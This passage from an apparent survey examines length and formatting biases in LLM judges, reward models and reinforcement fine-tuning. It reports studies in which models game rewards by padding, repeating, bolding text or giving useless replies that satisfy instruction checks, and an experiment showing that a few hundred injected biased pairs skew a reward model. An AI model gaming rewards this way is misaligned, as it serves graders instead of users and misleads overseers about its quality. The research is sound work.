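The model term represents the general difference between the two models, and the instruction term represents how hard each instruction is. Δ is the difference in length, σ is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ (phi) is how strongly length affects the choice. Because tanh flattens out, each further increase in length adds less. Suppose a model is exactly as good as the reference, φ is 1 and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer. The length term is then tanh(1), or 0.76, and the formula gives a win rate of 68%. Dubois and colleagues remove the effect of length by setting the length term to zero, which returns the win rate in this example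 to 50%.

With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the same instructions. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although chance could still explain the difference (p = 0.07). Open models trained on preferences lost the most places. Dubois and colleagues think this fits the idea that the developers of these models had exploited AlpacaEval's length bias.

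The correction for length is incomplete. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that one model's corrected win rate could still vary between 23% and 29% depending on the length instructions it was given. The paper argues that many questions have no well-defined right length, so developers should test whether a model can write to a length the user requests.

### Length or information?

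In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) propose that judges respond to how much information an answer contains, and that length matters mainly because longer answers usually contain more. The measurements above all treat length itself as what judges respond to. Hu, Song and colleagues divide a judge's view of an answer into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities that do not depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they measure as conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the question.

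In a test on AlpacaEval with GPT-4 as both writer and judge, GPT-4 did not judge answers by length alone. Repeating an answer so that it appeared three times in a row tripled its length without adding information, and the longer version won less than half of its comparisons with the original. Answers filled with broad, unrelated details also lost heavily. Answers won more often when the prompt asked for more detail and less often when it asked for concision.

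Human judges preferred the concise answers to the standard ones only 11% of the time, and the detailed answers 62% of the time. GPT-4's uncorrected win rates were close to this, at 16% and 66%, while the length-controlled rates were 35% and 54%. Hu and colleagues conclude that the correction removes something people value. However, Dubois and colleagues were estimating what would happen if the answers were equally long, so a difference from people's actual choices isn't in itself an error. A correction of this kind can bring the ranking of models closer to the public's while understating how much people like a detailed answer.

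Hu and colleagues prefer to compare each answer with a reference of similar length. Most of the benefit of DPO remained under this method. For the Tülu 2 model with 70 billion parameters, DPO raised the win rate by 8.3 points on ordinary AlpacaEval and by 7.0 points against references of similar length. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the gains were 4.7 and 3.2 points. Most of the improvement in these models' win rates therefore seems to come from something other than length, a much larger share than the 2% that Singhal and colleagues found on WebGPT.

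The theory is hard to disprove, because whenever a longer answer loses, one can say that its desirability must have been low. People also do not always want more information. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a user asks whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 preferred a reply of more than 575 words, while the human judges chose a much shorter one.

Preference training can produce a policy that writes longer answers without adding content, even if judges choose answers for their content. A reward model fitted to such choices would reward an answer for covering more points, and the extra length would be a side effect. The policy could earn the same reward with a dense paragraph and would gain nothing by padding. Yet the models in *Style-Debiased DPO* repeated a single sentence up to the length limit, which adds no information.

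## Lists, bold text and other format biases in preference training

Formatting is easier to isolate than length, because it is hard to lengthen an answer without changing what it tells the reader. Most chatbots write in Markdown, which marks bold text with two asterisks on either side and list items with a hyphen at the start of the line. A researcher can delete these marks without changing any words.

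### The matched-pair test

The usual test for format bias gives a judge two versions of the same answer, one with a feature and one without it. A judge with no format bias should pick each version half the time. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) studied seven features: length, bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and affirmative openings such as "Sure". For each feature except length, they collected 200 answers that had it, made a copy of each without it, and recorded how often various judges picked the original, counting a tie as half a win.

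| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation | Link | Affirmative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% | 80.5% | 87.25% | 88.75% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% | 77.75% | 75% | 85% |
| Pairwise-model | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 64.25% | 84.75% | 47.75% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 38% | 62% | 30.5% |
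| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 34.5% | 27% | 28.5% |

The five judges below GPT-4 Turbo are open models built on Llama 3. All six favoured bold, but they disagreed widely about emojis. A seventh judge, the implicit reward model of the DPO-trained model Zephyr, picked the bold version only 37.5% of the time. These differences seem to come largely from training data. FsfairX marked down emojis and exclamation marks, and Zhang and colleagues found that the winning answers in its training data were no more likely to contain them than the losing ones. Retraining a judge to remove some biases can also make another worse. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several biases other than the one for lists, preferred lists 84% of the time, up from 68.5% for FsfairX.

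A win rate measures how consistent a preference is, not how strong. A reward model almost never gives two answers exactly the same score, so a gap of 0.01 in favour of bold counts as a full win. *SteerRM* (2026) measures the size of the gap by subtracting the plain version's score from the Markdown version's.

Format bias can change how two responses are ranked even when their content differs. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts when the sun is 22° above the horizon. GPT-4 ranked the more rigorous of two correct solutions higher. After the researchers put some of the other solution's words in bold, GPT-4 ranked that one higher.

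### Do people share these preferences?

Zhang and colleagues also compared winning and losing answers in existing data. Both people and GPT-4 tended to choose answers with more bold text, lists and exclamation marks, but GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger, and only GPT-4 favoured emojis and links. But the people and GPT-4 judged different sets of answers, and a winning answer with a list may have won because of its content.

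*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested newer models on matched pairs. The bias score is the share of pairs in which a judge picks Markdown minus the share in which it picks plain prose, so 0 means no bias and 1 means the judge always picks Markdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68, Llama 3.3 0.40 and GPT-4o 0.10. In a separate test of length, Claude slightly preferred the shorter answer, so a judge can have a strong format bias without favouring longer answers. Requiring step-by-step analysis before the verdict lowered Claude's score to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 0.60.

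Two people judged 30 of the same pairs and chose Markdown 57% of the time on average. Four of the models chose it in 73% to 97% of those pairs. Soumik concludes that the models' preference is a bias and not a response to better readability. The gap is wide for most of the models, but with only about 60 human judgements, the 57% could easily reflect no preference or a fairly strong one.

### A few hundred biased comparisons are enough

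Zhang and colleagues tested how much biased data it takes to bias a reward model. They started with comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and removed every answer containing bold text or lists. They then added a small number of matched pairs in which the formatted version was always labelled the winner, and used the mixture to train a reward model based on Llama 3 8B.

| Share of biased pairs | Picks bold, after bold pairs | Picks list, after list pairs |
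|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |

The largest set of injected pairs contained at most about 500. That was probably enough because the two answers in each pair have the same words, so the reward model can fit the label only by scoring the formatting higher. Zhang and colleagues had also removed all formatted answers from the rest of the data, so it contained no examples of a plainer answer beating a formatted one. Ordinary preference data would contain some, so a few hundred injected pairs might have less effect.

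Deleting formatted answers can prevent the bias, but in another experiment this meant discarding 57% of the comparisons, and the resulting reward model was clearly less accurate on RewardBench. Zhang and colleagues had more success with a reward model that splits its score into two parts. Training pushes one part to track the amount of formatting and the other to be uncorrelated with it. The preference for bold fell from 89% to 54.5% and the preference for lists from 92.5% to 54%, with little loss of accuracy. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports the same two starting figures and a different method that also gets close to 50%.

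### How the bias reaches the policy

Zhang and colleagues then trained policies against the biased reward models. Their first starting model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, already tended to use bold text and lists, and DPO increased its use of both. This happened even with the reward model whose training data contained no formatted answers, which still had a slight preference for bold.

For a clearer test, they switched to a model that had only been through supervised fine-tuning and hardly ever used bold. The reward model in this experiment was trained on both kinds of injected pairs. They compared ordinary DPO, which collects answers once from the starting model, with PPO and with iterative DPO, which collects new answers from the latest policy in each of three rounds.

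| Policy | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.37% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |

DPO multiplied the overall odds of bold by about 12 and those of a list by about 2, though lists remained more common. The tilting formula applies to each prompt separately, so these overall figures are only a rough guide to the rewards, but they suggest that the reward model gave bold a higher reward than lists, and so that a policy's most common feature may not be the one that training rewarded most.

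The methods that collect new answers during training amplified the bias more. As answers with bold text become more common, more of them can be rewarded in the next round. Iterative DPO also loosens the KL penalty by replacing the reference model after each round, as DeepSeek did every 400 steps. The comparison with PPO is harder to interpret because its KL penalty started at 0.01, while DPO's was 0.1.

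This effect also appeared without an injected bias. An existing model, trained from the same starting point with iterative DPO on a larger collection of ordinary preference data, used bold in 41.5% of its answers.

Zhang and colleagues argue that policies exploit format because it is easier to change than content. Suppose a policy is answering a thousand questions about houseplants. Learning how often to water a cactus helps with only a few of them, and the policy may never produce the right interval for the reward to reinforce. Putting key words in bold requires no knowledge of plants and earns the bonus on every question, so the updates from all thousand questions reinforce bolding. The policy only needs to produce some bold answers by chance, and at a rate of 0.37%, a batch of 300,000 sampled answers would contain about 1,100.

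The other columns of the table fit this account. Scores in school mathematics hardly improved, and fell under PPO, while win rates on AlpacaEval doubled or tripled. AlpacaEval's judge, GPT-4 Turbo, favours bold text and lists in matched pairs, and the benchmark corrects only for length, so some of the gain may come from formatting. The policies may also have become better at following instructions, which is a different skill from arithmetic.

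### Rewards for a familiar manner

A reward model may also respond to a manner of writing that no count of asterisks would capture, including quirks such as frequent em dashes or the creature words that appeared in GPT-5 models. Fein and colleagues looked for rewards that depend on how much an answer resembles the writing of a particular language model. They measured this resemblance as follows:

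resemblance to model m = log-probability per byte under m − median log-probability per byte under the other models

Subtracting the median matters because plain, predictable text is probable under every model. A positive value means an answer is more typical of model m than of the other models.

They applied this measure to 4,800 answers, using ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and compared the results with the scores of five reward models. The average absolute correlation was between 0.08 and 0.12 for each reward model. Absolute correlations with individual language models reached 0.2 to 0.4, which corresponds to 4% to 16% of the variation in the ranking of rewards. The older OpenAssistant reward model was no worse than the newer ones, which largely lacked its preference for length.

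Quality can also produce such a correlation. If one model tends to write better answers, even an unbiased judge should give higher scores to text that resembles its writing. The measure therefore doesn't isolate the effect of style the way a matched pair isolates the effect of bold text.

This overlap with quality may also make the bias hard to remove. To reduce length bias, Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's internal activations on verbose and on concise answers, took the difference as a direction, and removed that direction from every activation. This lowered the average correlation between length and reward among answers to the same prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. They class sensitivity to a model's style among the biases that are hard to correct this way, because its signals are mixed with useful ones. Simple formatting may be easier to correct for. *SteerRM* identifies internal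 features that respond to Markdown and suppresses them without retraining the reward model.

### Style control on public leaderboards

Format preferences also affect the rankings companies use to advertise their models. In August 2024, LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, introduced style control in *Does style matter?* (2024). It works like the length correction for AlpacaEval, but the regression also includes the numbers of headers, lists and bold elements in the answers. Each feature enters as the difference between the two answers' values divided by the sum of those values. A 20-token difference in length therefore counts as 2% between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 33% between answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

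Length had by far the largest effect. A difference of one standard deviation raised the odds of winning by about 28%, against roughly 2% to 3% for each Markdown feature. Even so, some models' ranks depended more on Markdown:

| Model | Uncorrected rank | Length controlled | Markdown controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
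| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found that the style effects stayed fairly stable between April and July 2025. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, however, style affected votes differently in search, so the site returned its search leaderboard to the ordinary calculation in August 2025.

The best-known case of a model tuned for these votes is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that it ranked second on LMArena in April 2025, but fifth with style control. The version on the leaderboard differed from the one Meta released. Meta's announcement had mentioned an "experimental chat version", which LMArena, in a statement quoted by Simon Willison (2025), described as "a customized model to optimize for human preference". In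 the more than 2,000 comparisons that LMArena published, this version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emojis. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

Style control thus accounted for three places, while the two versions were thirty places apart. The Decoder notes that many models' scores were close together, so ranks can exaggerate such differences. Still, the custom version probably appealed to voters in ways the correction did not cover, which may have included its tone. When Chen, Chiang and colleagues added tone and emojis to the regression in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), the experimental Maverick fell in the ranking. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but the number of emojis had almost no effect of its own.

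### Bias or a sign of quality?

The largest recent study, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), analysed 137,113 votes between 116 models on Compar:IA, a leaderboard run by the French government. A difference of one standard deviation in the use of bold was associated with 19% higher odds of winning, compared with 9.1% for headers, 6.6% for lists and 3.5% for emojis. Adding controls for length and linguistic features reduced the figure for bold to 11%, slightly above the 8.3% for length. The contrast with Chatbot Arena may reflect different voters and models, and the two studies also scale the features differently.

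Controlling for formatting moved Mistral Large from 3rd place to 24th and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. Compar:IA's live leaderboard, which controls for length and formatting, moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st in July 2026.

Zilinskas and colleagues found no evidence that correcting for formatting makes the ranking a better measure of ability, though a first place for GPT-5.3 may look more plausible. Across 38 models, the uncorrected ranking correlated at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and the corrected ranking at 0.70, a difference well within chance. Better models may also format more, in which case the correction removes part of what makes them better. To separate this explanation from a bias toward formatting, researchers would need to have many people judge the same content with and without formatting.

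The value of bold also seems to depend on the length of the conversation. In conversations with a single user message, a difference of one standard deviation in the use of bold went with 30% higher odds of winning, but in longer conversations it went with only 7%. Length may not be the cause, because users decide for themselves whether to continue. But if preferences do change over a conversation, a policy trained mainly on first replies could learn to use more bold than people want in later ones.

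## Explicit length and format terms in reinforcement fine-tuning

Voters and reward models can come to favour bold text without anyone intending it. In verifiable-reward training, by contrast, developers usually write the style rewards themselves, as formulas that a program computes for each answer. This makes it easy to see what earned the reward, but not what the model will learn from it. Some parts of the training code also push answers to be longer or shorter even though they contain no reward for length.

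### The formulas

DeepSeek simply added R1-Zero's reward for reasoning tags to its reward for accuracy:

reward = accuracy + format

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model with the same sum of correctness and format rewards. Each reward was either 0 or 1, so a wrong answer with the required tags could earn as much as a right answer without them.

For R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek added a reward against mixing languages:

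language reward = words in the target language / all words

If the target language is English, reasoning with 900 English words out of 1,000 earns a reward of 0.9. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this reward slightly lowered the model's performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable reasoning.

A target-length reward depends on a number in the prompt. In *L1* (2025), a method for controlling how long a model reasons, each training question comes with a requested length, and the reward is

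reward = correctness − α · |requested length − actual length|

The coefficient α (alpha) sets the penalty for each token by which an answer misses the requested length. If α is 0.0003, missing by 500 tokens lowers the reward by 0.15. A policy can't earn this reward by always writing long answers, because it has to adjust to the length requested. Even a correct answer loses reward if it is shorter than requested. A variant called L1-Max treats the requested length as an upper limit instead.

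Developers also reward models for following instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a rule that every sentence must end with an emoji. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, give the usual formula:

reward = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

Each v is 1 if the answer meets that instruction and 0 otherwise, so an answer that meets two of three instructions scores 0.67. The formula does not measure whether the answer deals with the user's request.

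All of these rewards can differ between two answers to the same prompt, so all of them can change which answer is best.

### Better accuracy from a reward that ignores correctness

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, trained models to solve mathematical problems without checking whether their solutions were right. Their main experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, and a set of 17,000 problems, many from competitions. They ran GRPO with three different rewards:

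- The correctness reward was 1 if the final answer matched the known one.
- The format reward was 1 if the model put a valid mathematical expression in a box. A box containing 3/2 passed whether or not 3/2 was right, while an empty box or "x +* 2" failed.
- The format-length reward added a term for length to the format reward.

The length term uses x, the answer's length as a share of the maximum, and p, the share at which the term is highest:

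- if x ≤ p: length term = 1 − (1 − x/p)²
- if x > p: length term = 1 − 2 · ((x − p)/(1 − p))²

With p at its default of 0.5, an answer at a quarter of the maximum length scores 0.75, one at half scores 1, one at three quarters scores 0.5, and one at the limit scores −1. An answer without a valid box can't score more than 0 in total, whatever its length.

Xin and colleagues tested the trained models on three sets of competition problems. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent.

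| Starting model | Before training | Correctness | Format only | Format and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 62.7 |
| OctoThinker (Llama 3.1 8B) | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 13.7 |
| Mathstral 7B | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 31.8 |

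For the first 15 training steps, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved as fast with the format reward as with the correctness reward. About 85% of the overall improvement came in this phase. After that, the model trained with only the format reward hardly improved through step 100.

The model probably stopped learning from the format reward because GRPO uses only the differences in reward within each group of eight answers. By the end of a similar run, 96.3% of answers had a valid box. If the failures were spread evenly, all eight answers would pass in about 74% of groups, and the model would learn nothing from those groups. The length term still varies when every answer has a box, so the model can keep learning from it. Answers became shorter during the first 30 steps under all three rewards. With the format-length reward, they then grew again, by 14% in the final stage, while accuracy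 rose.

The format-length reward led the correctness reward by 3.8 points on the 7-billion-parameter model, but more than half of that gap comes from two problems on AIME 2024, one of the three tests, which has only 30 problems. It is safer to say that the two rewards did about equally well on the Qwen models.

### Abilities the model already had

A format reward can't teach a model algebra, and Xin and colleagues conclude that the training brought out abilities the model had acquired in pretraining. As evidence, they gave each model 64 attempts at every problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, the untrained Qwen model and the format-only model both solved 94.0%. On AIME 2024, the untrained model solved 63.3%, the format-only model 66.7% and the correctness model 73.3%. The gap between the format-only and correctness models is two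 problems, which could be chance, or correctness training may have added something that the format reward did not.

The untrained model seems to have lost many marks because of how it wrote its answers. They were often repetitive, sometimes with one box after another, but this cleared up within the first 15 training steps. A model may work out the right number and still fail because it never stops writing or because the grader can't read its box. When Xin and colleagues sampled answers with some randomness, format training raised the share of valid boxes on MATH-500 from 87.3% to 96.3% and the share of right answers from 61.7% to 70.1%. The two gains are almost the same size, as expected if training mostly made existing solutions gradable.

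In the same comparison, the gain from format training depended heavily on how researchers generated the answers. For the main results, Xin and colleagues always took the most probable next token. The untrained model then scored only 50.8% on MATH-500, so format training appeared to add about 22 points. With random sampling, it added about 8 points.

Some of the questions may have been in Qwen's pretraining data, so Xin and colleagues used three more tests that probably weren't in it and found the same pattern. Average accuracy rose from 5.2% to 14.6% with the format reward, 16.3% with correctness and 18.8% with format and length. The results depended more on the starting model. Training on format alone produced 91% of the gain that training on correctness did for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but about 59% for OctoThinker and 44% for Mathstral. Xin and colleagues expect their method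 to help little if the base model is weak at the task.

The model made similar gains without reinforcement learning. Throughout training, Xin and colleagues repeatedly had it write answers, kept those with valid boxes and fine-tuned it on them. It reached 71.3%, about the same as with the format reward. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of correct reference solutions instead lowered its score to 51.3%. The gains apparently came from training the model on its own solutions, filtered for a readable ending.

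In the format-only runs, a right answer earned no more reward than a wrong one with an equally valid box. The accuracy gain was therefore a side effect, and the training created no incentive to use the box as a means of being right. Someone who saw only the trained model might easily conclude otherwise, because its boxed answers were right more often.

### Length bonuses and repetition

The format-length reward worked only because it penalised very long answers. When Xin and colleagues set p to 1, so that longer was always better, answers soon approached the length limit and the training code cut many of them off. They saw the same with an earlier formula from *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025):

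reward = correctness + length / maximum length

By step 54, 52.9% of answers were cut off, often before the model had reached a result. Under this formula, an answer that runs to the limit earns 1 point even if it is wrong or unfinished, so length is the only source of reward on problems the model can't solve. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* also describes models exploiting such bonuses, and caps a related reward, for the number of reasoning actions in a solution, to limit this.

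Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, tried a more careful design. They wanted a model to be brief when it was right and to keep thinking when it was not. Their reward follows a cosine curve between two values:

reward = r_end + ½ · (r_start − r_end) · (1 + cos(π · L/L_max))

L is the answer's length, r_start is the reward at length zero, and r_end is the reward at the length limit, L_max. Right and wrong answers have separate values of r_start and r_end. For right answers, r_start is higher than r_end, so a shorter solution earns more reward, while for wrong answers r_end is higher, so a longer attempt is penalized less. An answer that reaches the limit gets a separate penalty.

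Suppose the reward for a wrong answer rises from −1 at length zero to nearly 0 near the length limit. The reward is −0.85 at a quarter of the limit and −0.15 at three quarters. A model that cannot solve a problem can therefore gain 0.7 points by writing three times as much.

Yeo and colleagues tested the cosine reward on a Llama 3.1 8B model they had already fine-tuned on long reasoning from another model. When the model was rewarded only for correct answers, its reasoning grew until it overran the 16,000-token window, and its accuracy in training collapsed. The cosine reward kept length and accuracy much steadier. But after enough training, the model began to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. It also wrote "alternatively," less often, a word the researchers counted as a rough measure of how often it tried another approach.

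The pressure to repeat was strongest when accuracy was low, as the example above suggests. Yeo and colleagues countered it by penalizing repeated sequences of words, applying the penalty to the repeated tokens rather than the whole answer. Reasoning became shorter and test results improved. When they reversed the length reward for right answers so that longer ones earned more, length grew explosively.

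They also found that reasoning became longer when they lowered the reward for right answers relative to wrong ones. They interpret this as learned risk aversion, in which the balance of rewards sets how confident the model must be before it is worth stopping. On this reading, the extra length comes from checking and doesn't require a length bonus.

Xin and colleagues give an example of repetition from their format-length training. A problem about two dog walkers asks for a value of x other than 0. The model derived x = 0, wrote that this was not allowed and that it would solve the equation again, and got x = 0 again. It repeated this loop many times in almost the same words. The researchers suspect that the length reward encouraged such loops. One example can't establish that, since the untrained model was also repetitive, and repetition fell sharply over training as a whole.

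### Tags without reasoning

Developers ask for reasoning between tags so that people can inspect it and so that the model works through a problem before answering. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, describe two ways models trained on medical questions can fail to serve this purpose. In one example, about a man with itchy, watery eyes, the text between the reasoning tags states that the best treatment is ketotifen eye drops without giving any reasons. In another, the model goes through the options step by step before it opens the reasoning tag.

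Tarek and Beheshti subtract two penalties from the reward. One applies when a separate language model measures the text between the tags as closely resembling a stock phrase such as "the correct answer is". The other applies when too many words come before the opening tag. These penalties are also based on appearance, so a model could avoid the one for stock phrases by adding a few sentences that look like medical reasoning, even if they have no bearing on its answer.

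### Instructions followed at the request's expense

Yoon and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that models can earn a style reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. They used the averaging formula above to train two sizes of Qwen3, each with and without a reasoning stage, and the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. After training, the models met the instructions on an average of 45% of test prompts, up from 27%. But GPT-5.6 Sol's rating of how well the answers dealt with the underlying request fell from 4.51 to 2.96 on a scale from 1 to 10.

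One user asked for an explanation of a Python function, with no word repeated more than five times. Before training, the smallest Qwen model gave a reasonable explanation that followed the instruction. After training, it replied with the single word "config". When asked to define four kinds of music in a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points, the trained model used the right marks but listed only the names, without definitions.

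Average quality fell by 2.05 points on prompts where the models had failed to meet the instructions before training but met them afterwards. Some loss might be expected there, since fitting an answer into an awkward form can make it worse. But average quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the models had already met the instructions before training.

The formula has no reward for brevity, yet the small Qwen model's average answer shrank from 485 to 152 tokens, probably because a short answer has fewer chances to break a rule about words. Instructions about individual words showed the largest rise in instructions met, the largest loss of quality and the most shortening. The ratings may exaggerate the loss of quality, since language models used as judges may favour longer answers, but a reply of "config" is clearly useless.

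Yoon and colleagues found a similar pattern in released models. They compared three pairs of Olmo 3 models from before and after verifiable-reward training, which included instruction following. In each pair, the later model met more instructions but gave worse answers. Among models from the leading companies, those that met more instructions also tended to have lower quality ratings. DeepSeek V4 Pro explained one topic well, but when the prompt also required the answer to contain exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and its rating dropped from 9.33 to 2.00.

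Raising the KL penalty to 0.05, fifty times the usual strength in these experiments, restored the small Qwen model's quality but left the share of prompts with instructions met at only 23.0%, compared with 22.2% before training. Yoon and colleagues next tried a bonus for answers to which the starting model assigned high probability given the request alone. The trained model's answers became repetitive, because a phrase that has already appeared several times is easy to predict. They grew to 1,677 tokens on average, and their quality fell to 1.91.

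This result complicates Singhal and colleagues' suggestion that the KL penalty deters repetitive padding. The penalty may deter the first repetition, but once a passage has started to repeat, further repetition can be very probable.

A bonus with limits worked better. Yoon and colleagues had the starting model answer each request with and without the extra instructions, and gave the bonus only when a new answer's probability lay between those of the two reference answers. Answers above the upper limit received nothing at all. On average across the five set-ups, the models followed the instructions on 35% of prompts and had a quality rating of 4.59, slightly above their starting rating.

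A model can pad an answer with irrelevant details without making it unusually long. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain why a set of permission rules had allowed or blocked an action. One checker rewarded it for naming enough features of the case to settle the decision, and did not penalise irrelevant ones. The checker's score reached 0.940, while the explanations' true quality, which the researchers could compute exactly from the rules, fell from 0.731 to 0.667. One answer from late in training named eight features when only three mattered. Word counts stayed ordinary, so a test for length would have missed the problem.

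### Length pressure from averaging the loss

Standard GRPO divides each answer's contribution to the update by the answer's length. Liu and colleagues showed that this weakens the penalty on long wrong answers. The effect on length is easiest to see at the point where a model either ends its answer or continues.

Suppose the model writes two wrong answers to a question, and their first 99 tokens are the same. At the next token, the model gives equal probability to ending the answer and to writing "Wait". One answer ends there, at 100 tokens, and the other continues with "Wait" and runs to 1,000. Both have an advantage of −1, because other answers in the group were right.

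| | Push on the end token | Push on "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| No division | −1 | −1 |
| Division by length | −1/100 = −0.01 | −1/1,000 = −0.001 |

The division makes the update discourage stopping ten times as strongly as continuing, whereas without it the update would discourage both equally. The next time the model reaches this point, it is more likely to write "Wait", although the extra 900 tokens did not make the answer right. If both answers had been right, the signs would be reversed and the update would favour stopping.

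Several experiments fit this account. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own answers produced longer outputs when wrong answers were included than when only right ones were used. In *R²PO*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the length of answers to 100 school mathematics problems early and later in GRPO training. Wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens on average, while right ones stayed at 212. The increase is small, and a model of this kind gets only about 20 of 100 such problems wrong, so the result may be noise.

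In GRPO, the advantages in a group add up to zero, so the pressures that right and wrong answers put on length partly offset each other. According to Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, this balance breaks down in GSPO, a variant that measures how far the policy has moved by the probability of a whole answer instead of single tokens. GSPO also divides by length, but its limits on large updates discard whole answers, and more wrong ones than right ones. Right answers then dominate the update and push the model towards shorter answers. When the researchers trained the same vision-language model with both algorithms and changed nothing else, answers grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO.

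Their correction, LUSPO, multiplies each answer's contribution by its length, which cancels the division. The rewards are the same as before, but the trained models wrote much more:

| Starting model | Length, GSPO | Length, LUSPO | Accuracy, GSPO | Accuracy, LUSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2,611 tokens | 3,940 tokens | 37.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 6,757 tokens | 11,014 tokens | 68.0% | 80.0% |

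Since accuracy rose too, much of the extra length was probably useful reasoning that GSPO had suppressed. The choice of training problems also affected length. Under GSPO, the vision-language model's answers got shorter when it trained on one set of questions, but longer when Liu, Yin and colleagues added harder mathematics.

Tang and colleagues used division by length in the opposite way, to stop answers from growing. They began without it because they wanted their base model to write more, and ended up with very long reasoning full of redundant and circular steps. They then trained the model on its shortest correct solutions and divided by length in the next stage of training. They also removed the KL penalty at that point, so we can't tell how much the division alone limited length. Leaving out the division lets length grow if longer reasoning is right more often, though it doesn't in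 itself reward length.

A format reward can affect length even if it doesn't count tokens. Tang and colleagues tested two versions of their format reward on a smaller model with 104 billion parameters. With one version, answers kept getting longer with no gain in reward, while with the other, the model learned to stop properly.

The length limit also affects how long answers get, because an answer that runs past it usually earns nothing. In Yeo and colleagues' runs with the plain correctness reward, the share of overlong answers rose and then levelled off, apparently because the lost reward had started to push length down. DeepSeek doubled the limit for R1-Zero to 65,536 tokens late in training, and both length and accuracy jumped. For the 104-billion-parameter model, a limit of 32,000 tokens instead of 16,000 led to much longer answers but hardly any more reward.

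Growth in length during training can also be a return toward the base model's original answer length. When Yeo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B directly, its answers became shorter and then longer again, but never exceeded their starting length. As they lengthened, the policy moved closer to the base model. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty was restoring the original length, in which case the model had not learned to reason at greater length.

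## Ends, means, habits and mere tendencies

Researchers who know exactly which formula trained a model can still disagree about what the training left behind. If a chatbot trained with a length reward answers most questions at length, it seems natural to say that the model prefers long answers, but this could mean any of four things:

- Length is an intrinsic end. The model wants its answers to be long for their own sake.
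- Length is an instrumental end. The model writes at length because it expects this to bring about something else it wants, such as a well-informed user or a pleased grader.
- Length is a habit. Certain cues, such as a user's question, set off long answers because training rewarded long answers after those cues, and the response no longer depends on whether its outcome is worth having.
- Length is a bare tendency. Long answers are probable, and no want or trained cue lies behind the probabilities.

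Long answers are probable whether length is an end, a means, a habit or a mere tendency, since even a model that wanted to write them would do so often. Calling length a mere tendency means that there is nothing more to it than this probability, as with the random draw between two stored cactus answers.

### What counts as wanting a long answer

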